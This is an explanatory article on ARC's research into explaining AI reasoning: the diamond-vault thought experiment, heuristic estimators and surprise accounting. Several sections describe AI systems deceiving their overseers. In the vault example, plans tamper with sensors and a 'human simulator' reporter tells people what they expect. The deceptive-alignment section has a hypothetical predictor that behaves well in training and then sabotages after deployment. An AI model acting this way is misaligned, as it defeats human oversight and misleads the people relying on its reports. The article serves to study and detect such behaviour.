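# Explanations of AI reasoning that hold whether or not people can follow them

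## What it means to follow, check and explain reasoning

An explanation of an AI system's reasoning is an account of why the system produces its outputs. A programmer can usually explain the outputs of ordinary software by reading the code. But modern AI systems learn their own methods from examples, and what they learn may be too large or too strange for any person to follow. AI safety researchers, mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether an explanation of such reasoning could still be reliable, and what would make it so.

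### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. In the thought experiment, a building full of sensors and computer-controlled actuators protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work all the actuators, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record next. Another part searches through many action sequences. People judge samples of the predicted footage, and a further model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage this model scores highly.

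A plan to shut one door is easy to follow, but many of the plans that the search finds are far too complicated to follow. People can still look at the predicted footage and see a diamond on its pedestal, but the footage looks the same whether the plan protects the diamond, lets a thief swap in a fake, or puts something in front of the lens.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues support adding them up to a point. But a system that searches hard enough for plans that produce good-looking footage may find one that fools all the sensors at once. An owner who keeps adding sensors is by then trying to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

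To predict correctly that the screen will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are the report's). The fact the owner needs is therefore somewhere inside the system, but neither the plan nor the footage reveals it. A trustworthy "no" to the question "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be reason enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the tampering works.

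### Following, checking and watching results

Following a piece of reasoning means understanding each step and why the steps together support the conclusion. For example, adding up consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. If we arrange each total as a square of pebbles, the next odd number is exactly enough to add an L-shaped border along two sides, which makes the square one row and one column bigger. Anyone who sees this knows that the pattern always holds and why.

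Checking asks for less. To check reasoning is to apply a procedure that tends to reject bad reasoning, whether or not whoever applies it follows the argument. A person can do this with each step of an argument and never see the whole. Consider the identity

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

A pupil can multiply out both sides, see the two terms in abcd cancel, and be certain that the identity holds. The pupil may still have no idea why the product of two sums of squares should be another sum of squares. The usual explanation is that when two complex numbers are multiplied, their lengths multiply too. An auditor who matches every ledger entry to a receipt without forming a view on whether the business makes sense is in much the same position as the pupil.

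A program can also do the checking. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can test every logical step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

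Nobody read the 17 million lines of code, but people did have to read the statement at the top to make sure it was the Riemann Hypothesis, because a checker can confirm only that the code proves whatever statement is there. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and the communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

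In the remaining case, nobody checks the reasoning and people go by results. Results can mislead, as an example from prime numbers shows. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and in every case that anyone has computed, the estimate is too high. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often. The first known stretch where it is too low lies near a number 317 digits long. Someone who relied only on the computed cases would have confidently concluded that the estimate is always too high.

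The vault's owner, who judges a plan by its footage, also relies on results. So does a company that tests an AI model by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The owner is arguably worse off than the number theorist, because the vault's search procedure selects plans for footage that looks good, while no such process selected the primes for looking regular.

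### Truth, validity and understanding

People often call an explanation "good" without saying whether they mean that it is true, valid or understood. An explanation is true if its claims about the system are correct, and valid if those claims support its conclusion. It is understood if the reader follows it, which depends on who the reader is. Because these properties depend on different things, there is no general reason to expect an explanation that has one of them to have the others.

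Logicians call an argument "valid" only if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Here the word also covers defeasible support, which makes a conclusion reasonable to accept now, though further argument might overturn it. Most everyday explanations provide no stronger support than this.

Suppose someone explains that the diamond will be safe tonight because the east door locks at midnight. The door does lock at midnight, so the explanation is true, but it does little to support its conclusion if a thief can come in through the roof.

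ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a late-2022 follow-up to the vault report, gives the reverse case, which shows why ease of understanding is a poor guide to truth. Normally, the picture of the diamond stays the same from frame to frame because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation is true, it supports its conclusion, and most people can follow it. If a robber swaps the diamond between two frames for a fake built to reflect light in the same way, the picture doesn't change. The old explanation still supports its conclusion and is just as easy to understand, but it is now false because no arrangement of atoms stayed in place.

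The Riemann proof shows that a proof can be valid even if people don't understand it. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026). In the same article, the number theorist Frank Calegari said that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

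Mathematicians began at once to make the proof easier to understand. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days of the release, Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic had cut the code by more than 99%, to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had also written 265 pages on the ideas behind it, though several intermediate results still had to be proved in a form that researchers can readily understand. The shorter code did not by itself make the argument easy to understand. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still cited the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human fully understood it.

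The Lean code shows that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but it doesn't show how Claude came up with the proof. A mathematician can accept that, because once the checkers have passed the theorem, its truth doesn't depend on how the proof was found. The vault's plan has no such verification, and the owner is unsure about things that the predictor represents but the footage doesn't show.

A certificate may belong to a different argument from the one people read. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.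 OpenAI has said that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch does not show that the written argument is wrong, but a reader who trusted it because a program had passed "the proof" would have been relying on a check of a different proof.

### Neural networks, weights and training

The predictor in the vault is a neural network, as are the language models behind products such as Claude. A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or codes that stand for pieces of words. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as turning every negative result into zero. It then passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. A large network has billions of weights.

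A network's weights usually start out random, and a procedure called training adjusts them. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones (this error is the loss), and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers write the procedure and choose the examples, but they don't pick the weights. They can read every weight in the finished network, much as one can read every line of Alpöge's code, and still not know how the network arrives at its answers.

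There are two ways to explain why the predictor outputs a picture of a diamond. The first, which ARC's 2022 post calls the teleological explanation, is that training pushed the predictor to match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put. The second, the mechanistic explanation, shows how these particular weights produce this output from this kind of input. ARC wants the mechanistic kind. It argues that the weights "screen off" the training, meaning that once the weights and the input are fixed, the output no longer depends on how the weights came about, so it should be possible to explain the behaviour without mentioning training.

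The history also doesn't determine how a predictor works, because two predictors could learn from the same footage and predict the same picture in different ways. One might treat objects as basic things that last over time. The other might simulate physics in detail, so that the diamond staying in place is a remote consequence of how light and atoms behave.

Christiano and colleagues give an example where this matters a great deal. The obvious way to extract the predictor's information is to attach a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions about the room. The training examples have to be simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, this reporter finds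 the diamond's location and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack" accordingly. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and outputs that.

The two give identical answers on the training examples, so their loss is identical too. They differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool a person, which is when the owner needs an honest answer. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, the human simulator will have the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. The report claims only that nothing in this method rules out a human simulator, not that training would produce one. Its goal is a method that works even in the worst case.

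### Deceptive alignment

A human simulator misleads people without having any aim of its own. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it aims to behave otherwise later. ARC gives the example of a network that learns to predict videos but ends up with the goal of maximizing paperclip production. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. Once people deploy it, it deliberately makes wrong predictions that help a robot rebellion and thereby increase paperclip production.

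The example in ARC's post is hypothetical. A long record of accurate predictions in training would normally count in a model's favour, but an honest predictor and the paperclip-seeking one would have the same record. ARC hopes that the two differ in mechanism. In training, the paperclip-seeking model's outputs vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Later, they vary with whichever answer serves its plan. An explanation of its behaviour in training would then no longer fit, and that mismatch could serve as a warning.

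### The question that divides the positions

If nobody can follow a system's reasoning, and its good results might come from either protection or tampering, what would an explanation of that reasoning have to be like before people could reasonably act on it?

ARC proposes a heuristic explanation, a formal account of structure in the system that remains open to revision. An algorithm can use it to estimate the system's behaviour even if no person ever reads it. Some people instead want a formal proof that the system will behave as it should, with a program to check each step. Others hold that people must be able to understand an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede take this view of mathematical proofs in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Supporters of this approach would have people check small parts of an argument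 and rely on the opposing system to point out where it is weak.

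## The case for explanations read only by algorithms

Most researchers who look inside neural networks want people to understand them at least partially, and they call this work interpretability. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), however, argues that networks will in general contain mathematical structure far too complex for anyone to understand fully, so a full explanation cannot depend on a human reader. ARC would write the explanation in a formal language, and it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use it to estimate something about the network, such as how often its outputs would be catastrophic. People would still choose what to estimate.

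ARC gives a simple example of how structure helps. Suppose a second program inspects the network's outputs and flags one as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which is true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold about once in 10¹⁸ outputs. We would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to find that rate by sampling, but only about three million to measure the three conditions separately. A person can understand this structure, but ARC believes that most of the structure in a trained network will be far more complicated, and that an algorithm could still use it. The post includes no test of this belief.

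In an earlier paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) explained why ARC was unhappy with both interpretability and formal proof. They doubted that every model works in a way people can understand, and thought it unclear what "understanding" a model would mean. Formal proof avoids that problem because a program can check it, but they saw no clear reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. A heuristic explanation would be read by a machine, like a proof, but its conclusions would be uncertain and open to revision, like those of interpretability.

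Christiano and colleagues compare proofs with tests to address how something nobody reads could still be an explanation. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on each of a thousand random inputs. That is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, and they concede that it is more convincing than a heuristic estimate, which might have missed something. But the tests would come out the same if someone had cryptographically scrambled the circuit, so the results don't show why it outputs 1. A short proof would have to identify the structure responsible. They think this makes a proof explanatory and that its certainty is a separate matter, so a less certain argument could also be explanatory. They admit that they can't define the distinction formally.

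### The presumption of independence

ARC therefore needs a kind of reasoning that is less strict than proof but still follows rules. Mathematicians already use such reasoning informally. The 2022 paper is mostly about mathematics and, according to Jenner's outside summary, *ARC paper* (2022), mentions AI safety only very briefly. The reasoning is easiest to see in number theory.

Write E[X] for the average value of a quantity X. The presumption of independence is the rule that, until someone gives a reason to think X and Y are correlated, we should estimate

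E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we have no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the rule in much the same form in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim it as their own.

Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. How many such pairs are there below one million? Around a number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. It is extraordinarily difficult to calculate how often n and n + 2 are both prime, but if we presume independence, the probability is

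1/ln n × 1/ln n = 1/(ln n)².

Near one million, this is about one in 191. Adding it up over every n below a million gives an estimate of 6,247 pairs. (The paper uses the density at the top of the range for every number. That is simpler and makes little difference for enormous ranges, but here it would give only 5,239.)

But n and n + 2 are related. Any prime n above 2 is odd, so n + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime and doubles the estimate.

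Divisibility by 3, by contrast, lowers the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But among any three consecutive values of n, one is a multiple of 3 and another makes n + 2 a multiple of 3, so only one in three avoids both. Since 1/3 is three quarters of 4/9, we should multiply the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning for 5 gives a factor of 15/16, and each larger prime lowers the estimate by less.

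| Divisibility arguments included | Estimated twin prime pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| 2 | 12,494 |
| 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| All primes | 8,248 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The first estimate is 24% too low. Together, the divisibility arguments raise it by about 32%, to within 1% of the true count, without requiring a list of twin primes.

### What makes an estimate defeasible

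An estimate like this can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the presumption of independence predicts about one twin prime pair. There are four, but we don't need a deep reason to explain the difference.

An estimate can also be wrong because everyone has missed a connection. Suppose we ask how often n and n + 1 are both prime. The same first step gives about 6,247 pairs below a million, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The estimate was defeasible, and a single argument overturned it. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility of a missed argument.

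A less obvious connection undermines the estimate for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If we treat the cubes as independent of the sums of two cubes, we should expect about three solutions in positive whole numbers up to a million, and almost certainly some solution eventually, but there are none. An algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Mathematicians proved this centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, which rules out solutions for every power above 2.

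The presumption has also led to a better prediction than Leonhard Euler's. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they thought convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn readers not to take the figure too seriously, because without formal rules for what counts as a heuristic argument, they can't guard against their own bias or tell how often someone could argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion.

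### The heuristic estimator

A heuristic estimator would supply those rules. It is an algorithm G that takes a formal mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns an estimate of Y, written

G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ).

A heuristic estimator is modeled on a proof checker. Neither has to come up with arguments, because people or other programs supply them. A proof checker can't settle a statement until it receives a complete proof or disproof, but a heuristic estimator always returns a best guess, even with no arguments at all. Its estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments it receives. It accepts several at once because one argument might overturn another.

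*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows how the heuristic estimator G should behave on a small problem. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Given no arguments, G should estimate each digit as 4.5, the average of the digits 0 to 9, so its estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the estimate should become 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Adding a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 should bring it back to 90. Given all twenty proofs, G should return exactly 78.

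Most useful arguments will be less direct than this. One example starts with fifteen balls placed at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving in a random direction at one metre per second. The problem is to estimate the chance that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds. The table's state at any moment consists of 60 numbers, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity, and the exact probabilities soon become too complicated to work with. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues treat different balls as independent, so they only have to track the distribution of four numbers. Their estimate is extremely close to 50%. It is also defeasible, since it leaves out the possibility that every ball starts out moving almost straight up and down the table, in which case the balls could stay on the left without ever colliding.

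Logic circuits are a step closer to neural networks. The same paper describes a small circuit with three inputs, each 0 or 1 at random. The last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two incoming signals is 1. If we treat every gate as independent, each signal is 1 with probability 3/8, and the output is 1 with probability

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64,

or about 47%. The true figure is 25%. The two signals share an input, so they agree more often than independent signals would.

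An argument about this circuit would include the fact that the signals are correlated. In one of the paper's methods, an argument is a list of the pairs of values whose correlation the algorithm should track. An explanation of a large network might be an enormous list of this kind, and an algorithm could use every entry even though a person would learn very little from reading it.

### What a good estimator has to satisfy

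These examples rely on our sense of what a reasonable estimate would be. To make this more exact, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. In the table, G(X) is the estimate of X based on the available arguments.

| Property | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | G(c) = c for any plain number c | Arguments that change the estimate of a known number |
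| Linearity | G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y) | Estimates of parts that don't add up to the estimate of the whole |
| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps G(X) ≥ 0 whatever else anyone adds | Estimates that contradict a proof |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves G(X) unchanged | A digit of √101 changing the estimate for twin primes |
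| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing | Persuasion by repetition, or by having the last word |
| Presumption of independence | G(XY) = G(X)G(Y) if no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related | Correlations assumed without a reason |

The requirements on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because the paper doesn't define "irrelevant" or "a reason to think".

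Even linearity excludes some estimators that sound sensible. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint between the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they sum to 1. But the midpoint estimator returns 1/2 for each, for a total of 2. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each, which adds up to the correct total.

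It is much harder to combine the presumption of independence with respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is 0.9, and so is the correlation between Y and Z. Nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z, so we presume it is zero. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

A square is never negative, so its average can't be negative. The mistake is ignoring that X and Z must be correlated, since both follow Y closely. A better default for their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the answer to 0.42.

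This case is easy to repair, but similar problems arise with patterns that involve more variables. Christiano and colleagues knew of no way to repair those without an exponential increase in computing time. An estimator could replace every negative answer with zero, but that would discard the information behind the estimate, and a simple version would break linearity.

In 2022, ARC's researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, has every property except respect for proofs. An estimator can be linear and respect proofs, but according to ARC's 2024 summary of its later work, some estimators that do both still behave unreasonably.

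### Selective arguments

Christiano and colleagues deliberately left off their list the attractive property that every new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Proofs never make the estimate worse, but valid heuristic arguments can. In the earlier twin primes example, the argument about even numbers is correct, yet on its own it took the estimate from 1,922 pairs too few to 4,325 too many.

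Someone could exploit this by choosing which digits to prove. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and proving only those would raise the estimate from 90 to 109.5. Proving only the other eleven, which are all 4 or less, would instead lower it to 58.5. All of these proofs are correct, but the true total is 78.

With only twenty digits, the two advocates would soon run out of things to prove, and together their proofs would give the right answer. The 2022 paper describes infinite sums for which this isn't guaranteed. These sums settle on a finite value, but their positive terms alone add up to infinity, and their negative terms alone to minus infinity. However many terms G has already counted, an advocate can find enough positive ones to push the estimate as high as they like, or enough negative ones to push it as low as they like. Proving that the quantity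 lies between two bounds doesn't necessarily help. The paper gives a case in which the estimate can swing back and forth forever, coming close to each bound in turn.

Having two sides argue in turn isn't enough either. Suppose that before weighting, a third of the terms in such a sum are +2 and the rest are −1, and that later terms get smaller weights. The unweighted terms average zero, and the weighted sum still settles on a finite value. But an advocate for a high total can reveal a +2 each turn, while the opponent can only reveal a −1. The −1 terms are more common, so the opponent's terms come earlier and get somewhat larger weights, but not large enough to offset the +2s. The estimate grows without limit even though both sides say only true things and make their best moves.

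Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody picked the arguments for their effect. If someone did, we should take that into account. For example, if an advocate searched for the strongest case for a high number and found only a weak one, that is evidence against a high number. But G receives only the arguments, not information about who chose them or why.

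They also think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. For something like the twin prime count, they want G to pass a stricter test. Some formal version of the standard argument should keep the estimate close to the corrected figure, whatever misleading arguments an adversary adds. They say that if selective arguments could prevent this for quantities in general, the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments would be called into question.

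The danger seems greater when no person reads the explanation, because someone who followed it might notice that it left out one side. Without such a reader, the protection has to come from the estimator or from the process that produces the explanation.

### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

The six properties leave much unspecified, and in 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed another, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory. If you expect tomorrow's news to raise your estimate of something, you should raise it today, so a consistent reasoner's best guess of their future estimate is their current one.

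They stated this principle in two forms. In what follows, Π is a set of arguments, and Π′, Π₁ and Π₂ are sets drawn from it. Iterated estimation requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G is the estimate the algorithm would return if it had all the arguments in Π. The outer G estimates that number from Π′ alone, and under the rule it should return its current estimate of Y. The rule is named after the law of iterated expectations, the equivalent rule for ordinary averages.

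In the square-root example, a proof about √101 could move the estimate to between 85.5, if the digit is 0, and 94.5, if it is 9. The ten possible estimates average 90, which is the estimate without the proof. Once G has the proof that the digit is 5, its estimate rises to 90.5, and its prediction of its estimate after the proof for √102 should also be 90.5.

Error orthogonality is more demanding:

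G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Here Y − G(Y | Π) is the error in the estimate of Y. Under the rule, this error should be uncorrelated with the estimate of any other quantity X, if that estimate uses only arguments in Π.

Error orthogonality rules out, for example, an estimator that moves only half as far as it should. When this estimator receives a proof that the digit for √101 is 9, it returns 92.25 instead of 94.5. For a 0, it returns 87.75 instead of 85.5. Its possible estimates still average 90, so it meets the requirement of iterated estimation here. But its estimate is too low when the digit is high and too high when the digit is low, so anyone who knows the digit can predict the error and correct for it.

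Neither rule solves the problem of selective arguments, because both take the set of arguments as given and ignore how someone chose it. Before G receives the proof for √101, the estimate is equally likely to rise or fall. But if an advocate reveals only high digits, the estimate will rise every time, and anyone who knows what the advocate is doing can predict that.

An estimator could also satisfy iterated estimation through a special instruction to recognize any question about its own future estimate and answer with its current one. This wouldn't make it any better at estimating anything else. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how G works in general, and they don't know whether the special instruction would be compatible with requirements such as respect for proofs. Both rules are also about G's estimates of its own output, so they do little to determine what it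 should return for simple expressions.

To avoid these difficulties, they tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over a known collection of problems. Under this version, the estimator's errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They tested it on two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of several correlated random quantities, and they showed that finding a suitable linear estimator is computationally intractable. The second was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries that is very hard to compute. They found an estimator that met the requirement, but it sometimes gave negative answers for matrices whose entries were all positive, even though the permanent of such a matrix must be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open how to state the principle properly.

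By 2025, ARC had adopted a more concrete goal called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling using the same amount of computation. ARC wrote that it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough.

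## Measuring how much an explanation explains

People judge an explanation partly by whether it makes sense to them. If only an algorithm will read it, we need another way to judge it, preferably a score that a program could calculate. Jacob Hilton (2024) proposed such a score in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It is based on the idea that a good explanation makes what it explains less surprising.

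The score, called surprise accounting, is in bits. A fair coin that lands heads carries one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row carry ten. In general, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The score has two terms:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts about the system that the explanation relies on but doesn't explain. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. A lower total is better. The terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it proves but, unlike those, they share a unit, so we can add them.

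Adding the two terms prevents an explanation from scoring well by simply restating the behavior. "The system does this because it does this" removes all the surprise from the second term but adds the same amount to the first.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its incoming signals are TRUE, an OR gate does so if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a signal. The upper and lower halves of the circuit each combine the same eight inputs through layers of four gates, two gates and one gate, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

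Without an explanation, each output might as well be a coin toss. The empty explanation costs nothing and leaves 256 bits of surprise.

A first improvement is to notice that the final gate is an OR. If we assume its two inputs are independent and each is TRUE half the time, the gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Each of the 256 outputs then takes log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, for a total of 106.25 bits. The gate could equally well have been an AND, so specifying that it is an OR takes one more bit, which brings the total to 107.25 bits.

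The NOT gates also follow a pattern. We pair each wire that enters a gate in the upper half with the corresponding wire in the lower half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In every later layer, and at the final gate, either both wires have one or neither does.

The first-layer gates in the two halves therefore receive opposite signals, with a correlation of −1. The correlation between their outputs depends on which gates are ANDs and which are ORs, and we haven't yet found a pattern in that. If a gate and its counterpart are of different kinds, opposite inputs give opposite outputs. If they are of the same kind, two ANDs never both output TRUE, while two ORs both do so half the time. The average is a quarter, the same as for independent signals, so gates of the same kind contribute no correlation on average. Since a gate and its counterpart are equally likely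 to be of the same kind or different kinds, the correlation halves at each layer and is −1/8 by the final gate.

This raises the chance that at least one signal is TRUE from 75% to 78.125%, and the remaining surprise falls by 15.08 bits to 91.17. But there are 15 pairs of wires, and each pair could have matched or differed, so describing the pattern takes 15 bits on top of the one bit for the OR gate, which makes it barely worth stating.

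The last pattern is that, among the other gates, the lower half has an OR wherever the upper half has an AND, and vice versa. By De Morgan's law, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Applying this law layer by layer shows that the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half. One of them is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. The seven pairs of gates add seven more bits, and no surprise remains.

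| Explanation | Its own surprise (bits) | Surprise left (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Full mirror pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full mirror pattern is also a proof, because it rules out a FALSE output for every input. The two explanations before it only make TRUE more likely, and they would also apply to many circuits that sometimes output FALSE. ARC doesn't expect the best explanation to always be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result looks random, we probably couldn't do better than treating the output as random.

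### When to stop looking

A score of 23 is much better than 107, but someone might find an explanation that scores 12. To test for this, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the phenomenon. Optimization is also measured in bits, since choosing one option out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of selection. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

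We know how much selection went into the circuit. Hilton chose the gates in the upper half at random, made a negated copy for the lower half, and joined the two with an OR. This fixed seven gates and 14 possible NOTs in the lower half, the type of the final gate, and the match between its two input wires. That makes 23 choices, the same as the score.

Hilton cautioned that the construction might be redundant in some way, and a smaller circuit shows that it is slightly redundant. In this circuit, the upper half is a single gate that receives x and y, the lower half is a single gate that receives "not x" and "not y", and an OR joins them. The circuit outputs TRUE for all values of x and y unless both gates are ANDs. So "the gates are not both ANDs", which has a probability of 3/4 and takes 0.415 bits to specify, explains the output as completely as "the gates are different", which takes a full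 bit.

We can make the same saving at all seven pairs of gates in the larger circuit, once we allow for NOT gates that make an AND act like an OR. This reduces the total from 23 bits to about 19. The circuit didn't need an exact mirror image, so a match between the score and the optimization doesn't guarantee that the explanation is the best one.

The test is harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody knows exactly how much selection training performed. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, includes one with ten weights that receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must pick the smaller. It fails about once in 13,000 tries. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network chooses correctly. The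 line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, so a₀ and a₁ must be almost equal there.

ARC counted 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether four of them were larger than 1 in absolute value. The comparisons in the four easier regions added four bits. In each of the other two regions, a₀ and a₁ agreed to within about one part in 2¹¹, which added 11 bits per region. The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing unexplained, because the calculation predicts the error rate very closely.

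ARC thinks the 40-bit score plausibly matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to make those pairs almost equal, and is relatively comfortable calling this a full understanding. This comparison is less exact than the one for the circuit. ARC's only firm limit is that the optimization can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. At 32 bits per weight, a common format, that limit would be 320 bits, eight times the score.

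The limit is more useful for ruling out explanations. The analysis of the ten-weight network goes through its regions one by one, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In a much deeper network, the same method would take far more bits than the weights contain, so ARC would not count the result as a full understanding.

### Lookup tables and memorized facts

Some of what a network does may have no pattern behind it, for example if it has memorized a set of facts. ARC considers a table of those facts a good enough explanation of the network's behaviour if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

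Suppose a network gives the correct yes-or-no label for each of 1,000 numbers. A table of the labels takes 1,000 bits to write down and leaves no surprise, while having no explanation takes no bits and leaves 1,000 bits of surprise. The total is the same either way. If the correct label is "yes" for even numbers and the network has learned to test for evenness, an account of how it does so could be far shorter than the table, and the table would be a poor explanation. But if someone chose the labels by tossing a coin, training had to fit 1,000 unrelated facts, and there is no shorter explanation to find.

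This resembles the way statisticians choose between models of a dataset. A model with more adjustable parameters usually fits the data better, even when it is only fitting noise. The Bayesian information criterion therefore charges for them. It is

k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. The first term corresponds to the surprise of the explanation and the second to the surprise that remains. The minimum description length principle is similar. It favours the model that gives the shortest total description when we write down first the model and then whatever the model leaves unspecified about the data.

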